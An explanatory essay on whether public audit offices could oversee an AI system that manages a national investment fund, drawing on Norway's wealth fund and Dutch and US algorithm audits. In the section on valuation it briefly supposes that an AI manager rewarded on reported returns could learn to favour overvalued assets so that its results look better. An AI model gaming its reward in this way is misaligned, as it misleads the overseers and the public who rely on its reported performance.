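# Public audit offices and the oversight of AI systems that manage public capital

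## Public audit offices and the AI fund manager they might have to audit

A public audit office, formally called a supreme audit institution, audits a national government on the public's behalf. Almost every country has one. Examples include the National Audit Office in the United Kingdom, the Government Accountability Office in the United States, and the Cour des comptes in France. These offices check how ministries and agencies spend money, and since about 2020 some have also checked how government algorithms work.

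Governments own investment funds, and the people who run them have begun to use AI. At the largest funds, people still make the investment decisions. An AI manager, meaning an AI system that makes investment decisions for a public fund without human approval of each one, would be new to audit offices. Whether an audit office could hold an AI manager to account, and what legal powers, records and staff the office would need, depends first on what these offices do now and on what "holding to account" means.

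### What an audit office does

The International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI) issues the principles and standards that public audit offices follow. Its *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) describes an audit as an orderly and impartial search for evidence on whether actual conditions, or a statement about them, match a set of criteria. The criteria can come from a law, an accounting standard, a budget resolution or accepted good practice. An auditor without criteria can offer only an opinion, which will matter for investment because competent people disagree about what makes a good decision.

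Every public audit involves three parties: the auditor, the party responsible for what is being audited, and the users of the report. The users are legislatures, oversight bodies, the people who govern the audited organisation, and the general public. In many countries the first reader is parliament's public accounts committee, which questions officials about audit reports. In some countries the audit office is itself a court.

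People easily confuse public audit offices with internal auditors, private audit firms and financial regulators. An internal auditor works for the fund, checks its controls and reports to its management or board, which may keep the findings private. A private audit firm gives an opinion on the fund's accounts, under contract and for a fee. Public auditors use the same method for financial audits, because INTOSAI has incorporated the international standards that private auditors use and adds no further requirements. But a public audit office can also examine whether the fund followed its instructions and whether the public got good value. A financial regulator enforces rules on the firms in a market, and can usually license them, fine them or order them to stop. An audit office examines a fund's activity, usually afterwards, and reports its findings, but normally gives no orders to a trading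 desk.

INTOSAI sorts public-sector audits into three main types. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, illustrates what auditors would examine in each. Norges Bank Investment Management, the investment arm of Norway's central bank, runs the fund.

A financial audit tests whether accounts follow the applicable reporting rules and contain no material misstatement due to fraud or error. In an audit of the fund, auditors might check whether the assets on the balance sheet had their stated value on the last day of the year.

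A compliance audit tests whether activities and transactions followed the rules that govern them. For a fund, the most important of these rules is the mandate, which is the set of objectives and limits that a legislature or ministry gives the fund's manager. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Strategy 28*, the Norwegian mandate caps unlisted real estate at 7% of the fund and unlisted renewable energy infrastructure at 2%. A compliance auditor would check whether the fund had ever exceeded either limit.

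A performance audit tests whether a public activity is economical, efficient and effective, and looks for the causes where it is not. In *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, the Norwegian fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen (2026), told a committee of parliament that the fund earned 0.28 percentage points less than its benchmark index in 2025, the third year in a row it had fallen short. A performance auditor would ask why, and whether better management could have avoided the shortfall.

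The types also differ in who does the measuring. In a financial audit, the fund presents its accounts and the auditor tests them. In a performance audit, the office normally chooses the subject and criteria and does the measuring itself, so it has no prepared statement from the fund to rely on. The most an office can offer in any audit is what INTOSAI calls reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence that the subject matter meets the criteria "in all material respects". This is a judgment on the subject matter as a whole, so individual transactions may still have been wrong.

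### What it means to hold someone to account

In everyday political talk, "accountability" covers almost anything good about government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined it narrowly enough that we can check whether it is present. He described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

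Neither transparency nor control is enough to pass this test. Nobody in particular has to examine what an organisation publishes, so a fund could put every AI decision online and still answer to no one. Control is broader than accountability because it includes orders, budgets and laws, which direct conduct without requiring anyone to explain anything. An off switch for an AI manager would be another example.

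Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since reporting and debate could be enough. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. These consequences can be informal: a minister may have to resign under an unwritten rule, and an official may suffer just from having to answer in front of television cameras.

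Tangen's appearance in parliament on 5 May 2026 illustrates the first part of the relationship, in which an actor gives an account, with reasons, to a forum that can question it. As head of the fund, he reported the shortfall against the benchmark, attributed it mainly to real estate, said "We are not satisfied with that", and described a change of strategy.

In this relationship, an audit office asks questions, often far more detailed ones than a parliamentary committee could, and passes judgment in a published report. The legislature creates the duty to answer through the law that gives the office its powers. Consequences also come mostly from other bodies. Bovens notes that audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Instead, parliament puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the agency. Bovens calls this indirect arrangement diagonal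 accountability. If parliament does nothing with a report, this route produces no consequences, however good the audit. The ordinary courts handle prosecution and civil liability. An audit office that is itself a court has its own authority over the officials who must account to it.

### How near an AI manager is

The best evidence on AI in a large public fund comes from Norway, mostly from the fund's own officials, who have reason to present their work well. At a seminar on 24 March 2026 they said that the fund would eventually let AI systems make some investment decisions under human supervision, but not yet, because the tools still made errors. Stian Kirkeberg, the head of machine learning and AI, said that around half of the fund's 700 employees were coding their own tools with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Staff used these tools mainly to gather information, for example to monitor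 companies for risk, prepare for meetings or simulate a contract negotiation. Kirkeberg told Reuters (*Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions*) that agents would in time make limited decisions on their own "and we just monitor what it does", though human oversight would stay essential. Nicolai Tangen, the fund's chief executive, added that a long-term investor is under less pressure to automate than a high-frequency trader. He named one exception, using AI to analyse when to trade.

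Later statements show wider use of AI but no handover of decisions to it. In the May hearing Tangen said that all staff used AI every day and more than half wrote code. AI was a significant one of several measures that cut the fund's trading costs by 30% between 2023 and 2025. In June an engineer at the fund described a system that screens all of the roughly 7,000 companies in the portfolio. It reads news, government filings and local media in several languages and flags possible risks, which human analysts then investigate (King, 2026, *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund*). In October the fund's specialist AI team still had only ten people, according to digi.no's *Mannstungt i oljefondets KI-satsing* (2026).

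So the Norwegian fund does not have an AI manager, but its screening system shows how the distinction between an AI tool and an AI manager could become unclear. An analyst who investigates only the companies that a system flags still makes the decisions, but the system determines which companies are considered. If it misses a company, perhaps nobody will examine it. An auditor who asked only whether a human approved each decision would find that one had, but would learn little about how the system limited the analyst's choices.

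### The example fund

A fictional fund illustrates the size of the task. It has assets of 4 trillion in its country's currency, which is 60% of the country's productive capital (the companies, plant and property that produce its goods and services). Its AI manager makes 200,000 decisions a day, 250 days a year, for a total of 50 million a year. The audit office responsible for the fund has 500 staff.

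If all 500 dropped every other duty and divided the decisions equally, each would have 100,000 to check a year, or 400 per working day, leaving 72 seconds for each decision in an eight-hour day. Nobody would audit this way, since auditors test samples and controls, but the figures show that human review of each decision could not replace human approval of each decision, however diligent the reviewers were.

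The volume is realistic. Norges Bank Investment Management handles 49 million transactions a year and has automated 98% of them, leaving about one million that still need some manual work. However, automating transactions is different from automating investment decisions. A portfolio manager's decision to buy a share can set off many transactions, all of which a computer can carry out, whereas in the example fund the AI makes the decision itself.

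Norway's fund owns on average 1.5% of the world's listed companies, but it invests abroad and so has little control over Norwegian firms. An owner of 60% of domestic capital would decide many shareholder votes at home. Voting is a large part of a fund's work, and the Norwegian fund voted on 76,000 proposals in the first half of 2026, according to Norges Bank Investment Management (2026). An AI manager with that power would choose which shares to hold and also help choose company boards across the country.

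Public budgets can also depend on such a fund. Norway's fund was worth 22,683 billion kroner at the end of June, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Record high krone return in the first half of the year* (2026), and it pays for a quarter of the national budget. Tangen (2026), in *The Finance Speech*, worked through a crash on the scale of the 1930s, in which shares lose 80% of their value. The amount the government could spend from the fund each year under its fiscal rule would fall from 579 billion kroner to about 290 billion.

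### The people behind the AI manager

An AI manager would still be at the end of a chain of people and institutions. The chain in the example fund has five links, and Norway has a rough counterpart for each.

| Link | What it decides in the example fund | Norwegian counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | The law that governs the fund, and whether an AI may manage it | The Storting, Norway's parliament |
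| Ministry | The mandate | The Ministry of Finance |
| Board | How much to delegate to the AI, and under what supervision | Norges Bank, the central bank |
| Operator | How to configure and monitor the AI, and when to stop it | Norges Bank Investment Management |
| Supplier | How to build, train and update the underlying model | Anthropic, for the staff's Claude-based tools |

Decisions made above a fund's managers can matter more than the managers' own. In a 2026 white paper, the Norwegian government attributed about 97% of the fund's value to the money paid in and the return on the benchmark index that the Ministry of Finance chose. The managers' decisions account for the rest. An AI manager with a looser mandate would have far more influence, but the ministry would have chosen to give it that mandate, and an auditor would want to know who made that decision and on what advice.

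Bovens calls the general difficulty the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders struggle to work out who should answer for it. A forum can hold the whole organisation responsible, or its head, or any member on behalf of all, or each person in proportion to their part in it. Bovens considers the last option the fairest for sanctions, but it is also the most demanding, because someone has to establish what each person did. AI increases the number of contributors. A bad purchase by the example fund might result from the supplier's training data, a setting the operator changed last spring, a limit the ministry wrote carelessly, or all three. The number grows again if staff write their own tools, as more than half of the Norwegian fund's employees do.

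The AI made the decision, but it is neither an actor under Bovens's definition nor a responsible party under INTOSAI's, because both must be a person or an organisation. A system built on a language model can still answer an auditor's questions at any length, and its answers may well be useful evidence. But fines and lost careers have no obvious equivalent for software. The operator can retrain or replace the system, which may improve later decisions, but the operator must justify doing so. The duty to explain therefore stays with the board and the operator, who did not make the decision and may know no more about the reasons for it than they can learn from the system's records.

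## How audit offices have examined government algorithms

Many ministries and agencies already have to justify decisions that software made or helped to make. They use algorithms to pay benefits, check passport photographs and plan police patrols. The Netherlands Court of Audit defines an algorithm as any set of instructions a computer follows to combine and analyse large amounts of data. This definition covers anything from a short decision rule for a grant to a neural network.

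The Court, a public audit office that does not try cases, published studies of government algorithms in 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2026. Together they cover every stage of an audit, from listing the algorithms to dealing with the response. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has published a long list of questions and procedures that auditors can use during an audit.

### Finding the algorithms

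Auditors need to know which algorithms exist before they can choose which to examine. For its 2021 study, *Understanding Algorithms*, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked every ministry for its most important algorithms that made predictions or recommended actions. The ministries reported many dozens. No more than a tenth were technically sophisticated, and none was fully self-learning. About a third made decisions automatically, but only in simple administrative tasks that did not affect private citizens.

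Some of the algorithms automated routine work. One was a decision tree that determined whether the owner of a listed building was entitled to a grant. Others helped experts. Sonar software, for instance, marked objects on the seabed before engineers began a project. A third group picked out cases for officials to investigate. The foreign ministry's visa software sorted applications into likely successes and complex or risky cases, which an official then checked. The screening system at Norway's fund does a similar job.

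In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations about their use of AI. They reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used, of which 167 were still experimental. Only 5% of the 433 appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register.

For 35% of the systems in use, organisations could not tell the Court whether the system met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set goals beforehand. Organisations had stopped using another 141 systems, and said that 82 of these had performed as expected or better. These are the organisations' own assessments, so they do not measure how well the systems actually performed.

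An inventory of the example fund would include its AI manager, along with the data feeds, risk models and tools written by staff for their own use that could affect what the AI buys. The operator might not have a complete list of these.

### Choosing which ones to audit

The Netherlands Court of Audit chose nine algorithms for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), each from a different organisation, after carrying out its own risk analysis. It looked for algorithms with a large impact on citizens or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use. It also wanted a range of policy areas and technical types, and it considered only algorithms in current use. Because the nine were not a random sample, the results cannot show how many of the government's other algorithms would have failed the audit.

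The Court had good reason to do its own risk analysis. New EU rules place extra conditions on high-risk AI systems, and the Court concluded in 2024 that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The organisations had classified most of their systems as "minimal risk", and for more than half of their systems they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. A fund's operator would have a similar incentive if a low-risk label meant fewer audits.

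### Setting the criteria

The Dutch government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court wrote one in consultation with many government organisations. It drew largely on existing laws and technical standards. The framework has five headings:

- **Governance and accountability:** whether the organisation has defined its goals, roles and risks, and has agreed with outside parties who is responsible for what.
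- **Model and data:** whether the data are good enough, whether they contain undesirable bias, and whether anyone tests the output.
- **Privacy:** whether the algorithm complies with data protection law, chiefly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.
- **IT general controls:** the ordinary safeguards around any computer system, such as passwords, access rights, logs, backups and control over changes.
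- **Ethics:** respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explainability. Auditors consider these under the other four headings instead of testing them separately.

The Court tested the framework on three algorithms: a decision tree that recommended which citizens' applications to check, a system that detected unusual objects for inspectors, and a facial recognition system that controlled entry to a building or site. It concluded that it could analyse all three and that they "were not black boxes". This is encouraging, but three cases from 2021 are weak evidence that auditors could analyse an AI manager. With deep learning, an assessor often cannot see which features of the data mattered most to a prediction.

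Most of the framework would apply to an AI manager with little change. Privacy would matter less, and the fund's mandate would need to be a prominent criterion.

### Gathering evidence and running tests

GAO published its framework in June 2021 for auditors and the agencies they examine. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), GAO developed the framework from a forum of experts, interviews and a literature review. The full document sets out 31 practices under four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. For each practice, GAO lists questions and audit procedures. In nearly all the procedures, the auditor collects documents, reviews them and interviews the people responsible. The table gives one shortened example for each principle.

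| Principle | Question | Part of the audit procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | How does the AI system help the organisation meet its goals? | Determine whether it works more effectively, efficiently and economically than conventional approaches |
| Data | Are the data used to develop the system accurate, complete and valid? | Run a statistical analysis on samples of the training data |
| Performance | Was the training process appropriate for each component? | Obtain the models and code, and run test cases through the models |
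| Monitoring | Has the organisation set an acceptable range for drift? | Review the statistical tests and assess whether the range is appropriate |

Drift is a change in conditions that can make a system less accurate over time. In data drift, the inputs stop resembling the data the system was trained on. In model drift, the relationship between the inputs and the predicted outcome changes. A participant in GAO's forum said that a system trained on traffic patterns from 2019 might not have been useful in 2020, when the pandemic reduced traffic. Similarly, an AI system managing public capital could become less accurate if it was trained on a decade of low interest rates and rates then rose.

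Documents can show that an organisation says it tested its system, but an auditor can run test cases to find out whether the system produces the results the organisation reported. GAO cites *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, a 2020 white paper by the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, for several points about testing. Two of these points would be useful for an investment system.

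An overfitted model performs well on familiar data and poorly on new data. Developers inflate the test results if they use some of the same data for training and testing. Suppose they trained the example fund's AI manager on share prices from 2005 to 2025 and then reported the returns it would have earned in those same years. The system might simply have learned which shares went up. An auditor would ask for results from a period outside the training data.

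The white paper also covers measuring accuracy separately for each group that a system affects. GAO is concerned with demographic groups, but the same calculation applies to companies. For example, a screening system might classify 95% of a fund's companies correctly overall. If large companies make up 90% of the portfolio and the system classifies 99% of them correctly, it classifies only 59% of the small ones correctly, which the overall figure would not show.

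GAO's procedures for human supervision include comparing the workloads of the people and the AI system, and checking that the people receive accurate information they can interpret. GAO borrows three categories from a Singaporean framework. A human "in the loop" makes the final decision, a human "on the loop" monitors the system and can take over, and a human "out of the loop" cannot override it. The Norwegian fund's head of AI was describing humans "on the loop" when he said that staff would "just monitor" what future agents do. At the example fund, 20 people monitoring 200,000 decisions a day would have 10,000 each, and an auditor would want to know what they could notice in the less than three seconds available per decision.

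The framework sets few fixed thresholds for passing. For instance, the organisation decides how much drift is acceptable, and the auditor judges whether that choice suits the risks. This makes the framework usable for almost any system, but it lets an operator reply that its own range was just as reasonable. One forum participant warned that current methods might not give enough confidence in a system's robustness. In that case, GAO suggests that organisations might rely less on the AI, supervise it more closely or redesign it to make testing easier.

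### The nine Dutch algorithms

The Court's 2022 audit applied its framework to the nine algorithms with the following results.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all basic requirements |
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Decides whether applicants are medically fit to drive | Met all basic requirements |
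| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks the regularity of benefit payments | Met all basic requirements |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps decide which businesses receive COVID-19 support | Weak IT general controls |
| Benefits department of the tax authority | Helps award housing benefit | Weak IT general controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension applications | Weak IT general controls |
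| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Could not verify the algorithm's accuracy; unclear responsibilities after outsourcing |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether foreign nationals are already registered | Unclear responsibilities after outsourcing |
| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | No check for bias |

The most common failure, found at six of the nine organisations, was not knowing which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Someone without permission could therefore have corrupted or deleted the data. At the example fund, the same weakness could let an employee change what the AI buys without anyone knowing who did it.

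An algorithm could make decisions automatically and still pass an audit. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that the system for judging medical fitness to drive, which decides automatically, met every basic requirement. The police system failed to meet several, although it only produced forecasts for officers to use. The results differed because of how well each organisation controlled its algorithm.

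The passport case most resembles that of a fund that buys its AI from a supplier. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the development and management of its algorithm without agreeing who was responsible for what. It could not independently check whether the algorithm judged photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. It had also not assessed the consequences for data protection. The Court recommended that ministers document agreements with suppliers, monitor compliance continuously, protect algorithms with effective IT controls, and check regularly for bias during design and use.

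The Court did not assume that switching off an algorithm is safe. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using one that assessed applications for personal budgets. Stopping such an algorithm leaves civil servants with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse. The example fund would have a much bigger problem, since no staff could take over 200,000 decisions a day at short notice.

### The response to the audit

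The state secretary for digitisation took immediate action and said she would work with the organisations on the shortcomings. But she did not run the organisations that had failed. The interior ministry's formal response, *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022), describes her responsibility as a coordinating one, and she replied to the Court on that basis.

The police and the migration service were less receptive. The Court called their response "particularly worrying" because it seemed to conflict with the state secretary's intentions. It could not order either body to change anything, and instead said that the responsible minister should ask them to address the risks. Bovens calls this indirect route diagonal accountability.

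Part of the dispute was about the audit criteria. In September 2022 two members of parliament asked the Dutch justice ministry to explain the objection that the Court should have tested the police against the Police Data Act. The Court had based its privacy requirements largely on the General Data Protection Regulation, but police data is processed under the separate act. Whatever the merits of the objection, it let the argument shift from what the police had done to which law the auditors should have used. A fund's operator could try the same tactic if the auditor had not settled in advance which laws and which version of the mandate applied.

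The government also defended the police algorithm, the Crime Anticipation System. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, it argued that the system limited how far the algorithm could reinforce any police bias. The system's entry in the official Algorithm Register, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, supports this only in part. According to the entry, the software divided each area into squares of 125 by 125 metres and estimated the risk of crime in each. Much of the data came from citizens' reports, but the inputs also included the number of known suspects living nearby. Who becomes a known suspect depends partly on where the police have looked, so only a test could have shown whether the forecasts were biased.

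Parliament's digital affairs committee followed up by sending the state secretary written questions about the government's response to the audit. She answered them in October 2022 (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2022). The police phased out the system from 1 December 2025, three and a half years after the audit and ten years after introducing it.

The register attributes the decision to one of the police's own regular evaluations, not to the Court. Governments drop automated systems fairly often. Carnegie UK's *Automating Public Services* (2024) identified 61 cases in Australia, Canada, Europe and elsewhere. So when a cancellation follows an audit, that is weak evidence that the audit caused it.

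### A second police system in 2026

The Court returned to the police in its audit of the justice ministry's 2025 annual report (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*). It examined how a team that works on major roads used iTrechter, a system that searches data from sensors, such as number-plate cameras, for signs of crime. The police write profiles of suspicious behaviour, and iTrechter reports a "hit" when a vehicle fits one. Officers then decide which hits to pursue, but a single hit is not enough for them to use their powers.

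The auditors checked 48 risks from the 2021 framework and, for the most important requirements, rated the remaining risk as high, medium or low. They found that the police controlled most of the risks fully or partly. A public prosecutor had to approve each profile before use, and no profile could run for more than a year. Officers regularly discussed the profiles with the people who built them, so errors were corrected quickly.

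Serious gaps remained. The police had not carried out the data protection impact assessment that the law required. The software was so outdated that it could fail beyond repair, and the police had been planning to replace it for five years. The Algemene Rekenkamer told parliament in *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2025* (2026) that about half of the profiles it examined lacked an explicit justification for the personal data they used. The police had reduced the risk of direct discrimination by choosing characteristics based on objective information, but they had done nothing about indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral characteristic puts one group at a disadvantage.

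Members of parliament also asked why the police could not show the auditors that iTrechter was fully secure. The Court explained that parts of the software were too old for the police to show that they had followed current security principles. A stronger legal right to documents would not have produced this evidence, because the police were not withholding it.

### Good controls and good decisions

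The iTrechter audit also showed that an auditor may learn little about a system's results. The police did not track what happened after a hit on the profiles used by the team on major roads, so the Court could not establish how many hits officers had pursued or how many of those had led to anything. The police considered the system very valuable, and it may have been, but nobody had figures to show this.

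When parliament asked the Court how it had checked the cameras' technical operation against privacy law, the Court answered that it had not investigated this and had examined only how the police controlled the risks of iTrechter itself.

Many government algorithms produce answers that an auditor could check, by comparing a housing benefit decision with the law, the owner matched to a number plate with the vehicle register, or a crime forecast with the crimes later reported. Investment decisions are harder to assess because they involve discretion and have no single right answer when they are made. The later profit or loss is not a reliable guide to whether a purchase was careful or reckless.

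GAO comes closest to addressing this problem when it tells auditors to compare an AI system with conventional approaches. An auditor could compare the example fund's returns with those of human managers over several years. This would help show whether using the AI had been worthwhile overall, but it would be little help in judging any one decision.

Suppose the example fund's AI manager spends 10 billion on a shipping company that collapses a year later. An auditor using the Dutch and American methods could establish that the purchase complied with the mandate, that only authorised staff had access to the system, that the operator had tested the current version and that the data were reliable. The purchase could meet all these conditions and still be foolish. To show that it was foolish, the auditor would need a standard for what a competent manager would have done with the same information,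 and neither framework provides one.

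## What audits of public investment funds have exposed

Auditors already examine public funds managed by people, and here too they have no agreed standard for a good investment. Audits in Norway have still found an overgenerous contract, broken limits, uncertain figures and a badly drafted instruction.

### Who audits what in Norway

Three bodies check the Government Pension Fund Global, which the central bank, Norges Bank, manages. The *Report for 2025* by Norges Bank's Supervisory Council (2026) describes how they divide the work.

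| Body | Whom it answers to | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory Council | Parliament, which elects its 15 members | Whether the bank's Executive Board keeps proper control and follows the law and the mandate |
| External auditor, currently EY | The Supervisory Council, which appoints it | Whether the accounts give a true and fair view |
| National Audit Office of Norway (Riksrevisjonen) | Parliament | The government's accounts, and how the Ministry of Finance oversees the fund |

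The Supervisory Council receives the minutes of every Executive Board meeting and can ask for more information. Its office has only seven people, so it hires consultancies for larger reviews. It examines the processes and documents behind the board's discretionary decisions, but does not supervise how the board uses its discretion. For instance, it could ask whether the board had a proper analysis of a company before deciding to keep its shares, but not whether keeping them was wise.

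The National Audit Office of Norway builds partly on the work of EY, the fund's external auditor. EY goes through the results of the fund's financial audit with the office, which uses them when it audits the government's accounts. The office has many other duties, and its *Annual Report 2024* lists 424 employees and audits of 235 sets of annual accounts.

Riksrevisjonen (2010) explained the fixed order of its annual report to parliament in its report on the 2009 accounts. Auditors first raise their findings with the agency and its ministry. The office then publishes its criticisms, its questions to the minister, the minister's full reply and its final statement in one document.

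Norges Bank did not give the office the 2009 pay figures it requested for executives at Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), arguing that the bank's own accounts already disclosed what the law required. The ministry later drafted a rule that would make the bank publish these salaries.

### A fee without a ceiling

In autumn 2008 Norges Bank hired an outside firm to invest part of the fund, for an uncapped fee that rose with the firm's returns. The fee would have reached about 900 million kroner under those terms, according to Riksrevisjonen. The bank renegotiated the contract in autumn 2009, capped the fee and paid the firm about 500 million kroner that year.

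The fund's 45 external managers ran about 316 billion kroner in total and earned 1.4 billion in performance fees in 2009. This firm managed about 3.3 billion at the end of the year, roughly 1% of the total, yet its fee equalled more than a third of the 1.4 billion. The audit office did not name the firm, but a trade article, *Norway's auditor slams manager fees as 'reprehensible'*, identified it as Pheim Asset Management of Malaysia.

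The office called the contract *kritikkverdig* ("worthy of criticism"), which IPE, a magazine for pension investors, translated as "reprehensible". The office also criticised the Ministry of Finance. The ministry's agreement with the bank entitled it to a copy of the fee terms in each new contract, and to see any contract on request, but the ministry had no routine for checking them.

The ministry replied that hiring managers was the bank's job. Parliament's finance committee had said that continuous, detailed control of the bank was neither possible nor desirable, and the bank's own bodies were responsible for managing risk even when they outsourced the investing. The ministry also passed on the bank's statements that the firm had never submitted a claim for 900 million and that the bank had withdrawn its entire original investment of about 2.8 billion by the end of 2009, so the remaining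 3.3 billion was all profit. In public, state secretary Hilde Singsaas argued that when external managers earned a lot, the fund had earned far more.

The bank's first point does little to answer the criticism, because the office had written that the contract *would have* produced a claim of 900 million, although IPE reported that the manager had claimed it. The profit is a better defence, but it does not show how much the firm's skill contributed. Markets recovered strongly in 2009, and the fund's benchmark index returned 21.5%. An uncapped fee also gives a manager a reason to gamble, because the manager shares in the gains while the fund bears the losses. NBIM recognises this danger in its account of its fees, which says it holds back part of what managers earn until they have done well over a long period, so as not to reward "high levels of risk-taking or short-term luck".

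The Auditor General, Jørgen Kosmo, stood by the criticism of both the bank and the ministry. Norges Bank (2011) later told the ministry, in its submission on *Report No. 15 (2010-2011) to the Storting*, that no external manager could now receive more than 25 million US dollars a year for any one mandate. A manager that earned more could receive the rest later, but only if it maintained its excess return. The ministry also proposed adding a requirement for fee ceilings to the fund's mandate.

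The bank renegotiated the contract and began putting ceilings in all new ones in 2009, a year before the audit report came out. The audit therefore did not save the 400 million kroner, although it probably helped turn the bank's new practice into a binding rule. IPE presented the new limit as a response to the Auditor General, which probably overstates the audit's effect.

External managers remain expensive. NBIM budgeted 4.4 billion kroner for them in 2026, about 45% of its operating costs, to run about 5% of the fund. An AI manager could replace many of these firms, but its supplier would also charge a fee. Suppose the example fund pays its supplier 5% of any return above the benchmark. If the AI beats the benchmark by half a percentage point, the fund gains an extra 20 billion and the supplier earns 1 billion. If the AI takes much more risk and beats it by three points, the supplier earns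 6 billion. If it then falls three points short the following year, the fund loses 120 billion relative to the benchmark and the supplier pays nothing back. Human managers have to decide to take more risk themselves, whereas a supplier with this contract could increase the system's risk through an update that the operator might not notice.

### Profits that depended on the method

In the same report, Riksrevisjonen questioned a much larger number, the fund's reported 2009 return of 613 billion kroner before currency effects. It found significant uncertainty about whether this reflected the real change in value.

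The problem was how to separate a change in an asset's price from a change in the exchange rate. For example, a share bought some years ago for 100 dollars might be worth 60 dollars at the start of the year and 80 at the end, while the dollar falls from 7 kroner to 6. Its value in kroner rises from 420 to 480, a gain of 60. NBIM's method applied the exchange-rate change to the original cost, which gives a currency loss of 100 kroner and therefore a price gain of 160. A method based on market value applies it to the 60 dollars the share was worth at the start of the year, which gives a currency loss of 60 kroner and a price gain of 120. Both methods give the same total, but NBIM's makes the investments look more successful.

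The auditors recalculated the results for holdings worth 312 billion kroner, using NBIM's method and two based on market value. Price gains were 13 to 15 billion higher under NBIM's method than under the other two. NBIM replied that its choice of method could affect a single year but would not distort the results systematically over time. The ministry agreed that the issue was important and said that new accounting rules would deal with it. The fund's profit after currency effects, 192 billion, was correctly reported.

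The auditors could do this work without judging individual investments because they had the data and could run the calculation themselves. They also found weaknesses in the checks on the figures. NBIM compared its calculated returns with its accounts but had not defined how large a discrepancy was acceptable. The person making the comparison approved any difference based on experience, and differences were typically between 10 and 100 million kroner. A consultancy that recalculated the returns for the ministry had used a different method from the one it described in its reports.

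Valuation problems would persist under an AI manager, and could get worse if the operator trained or rewarded the system on reported returns. The system might then learn to favour assets whose reported values make its returns look better than they are. The risk is greatest for assets without a market price, such as unlisted companies. If these made up a fifth of the example fund, valuing them 5% too high would overstate the fund's assets by 40 billion.

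Norway has so far checked the valuation process for unlisted assets. The consultancy BDO reviewed it for the Supervisory Council and concluded in 2025 that the framework met the mandate's requirements. The council's members then asked who monitored the outside valuers' work and methods.

### Limits that did not hold

In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the fund exceeded its main limit on active management, which restricted how far its return was likely to differ from the benchmark's. At the start of 2009 its net borrowing was 18.2% of its assets, or 410 billion kroner, which was above the Executive Board's limit of 10%. The board had not specified whether the limit applied to net or gross borrowing, but gross borrowing cannot be lower than net, so the fund was over the limit either way.

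The audit office criticised the lack of overall rules on borrowing when it examined the 2008 accounts. Parliament's scrutiny committee responded that the new guidelines must make transactions traceable and open to control. The ministry drafted rules that would allow borrowing to manage the fund efficiently but not to increase its exposure to risky assets, and the audit office closed the case.

Software could block some breaches. An operator could program an AI manager to refuse any purchase that would take borrowing above 10%, though the operator would first have to define "borrowing". But a fund can exceed a limit on expected volatility without buying anything, because the estimate rises when markets become turbulent. The AI manager would then have to break the limit or sell while prices were falling. The example fund, which holds 60% of the country's productive capital, would find few buyers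 at home and could make the fall much worse.

The office also criticised the fund's investments in American mortgage bonds. External managers had made all of these investments, and NBIM had no expertise in the field until 2007. The managers had borrowed 50 billion kroner against the portfolio, and the loans had to be repaid when NBIM dismissed several of them. A fund that bought an AI manager from a supplier, without employing anyone who understood it, would repeat the mistake of relying on outside managers without in-house expertise, and on a larger scale.

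The fund also held bonds in companies that the Ministry of Finance had excluded on ethical grounds, although the ministry's policy covered both shares and bonds. In April 2008 the ministry sent Norges Bank a letter excluding the mining company Rio Tinto, but the fund bought Rio Tinto bonds in June and did not sell them until 2009. The ministry explained that someone had accidentally left bonds out of a similar letter in 2007 and that later letters had repeated the mistake. At the end of 2008 the fund's bonds in companies it should have avoided were worth about 479 million kroner, or 0.03% of its bond holdings.

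The sum was small, but the error is serious for an AI manager. A system that followed the letter exactly would also have bought the bonds. To avoid them, it would have had to follow the policy behind the letter and go beyond the wording of its instructions, which an operator might not want it to do in other cases. An auditor would need to see the instruction as the system received it, because the policy alone would not reveal the mistake.

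### What a clean review missed

In 2024 the consultancy Menon Economics reviewed the fund's investments in Israel for the Supervisory Council and concluded that Norges Bank was following its mandate and guidelines. The following year the Supervisory Council found that the bank had more freedom than it had realised. The bank could sell holdings because of their risk without waiting for a recommendation from the Council on Ethics, the independent body that advises it on excluding companies.

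The Supervisory Council asked why it had not heard about this during the review. Norges Bank answered that the guidelines had not changed and that managing the fund had always involved discretion, but accepted that it might not have explained this well enough. Menon's conclusion may still have been correct. A manager can obey every rule while its supervisors misunderstand how much discretion the rules allow. This problem would grow with an AI manager, since its operator might not know everything the system could do within its mandate.

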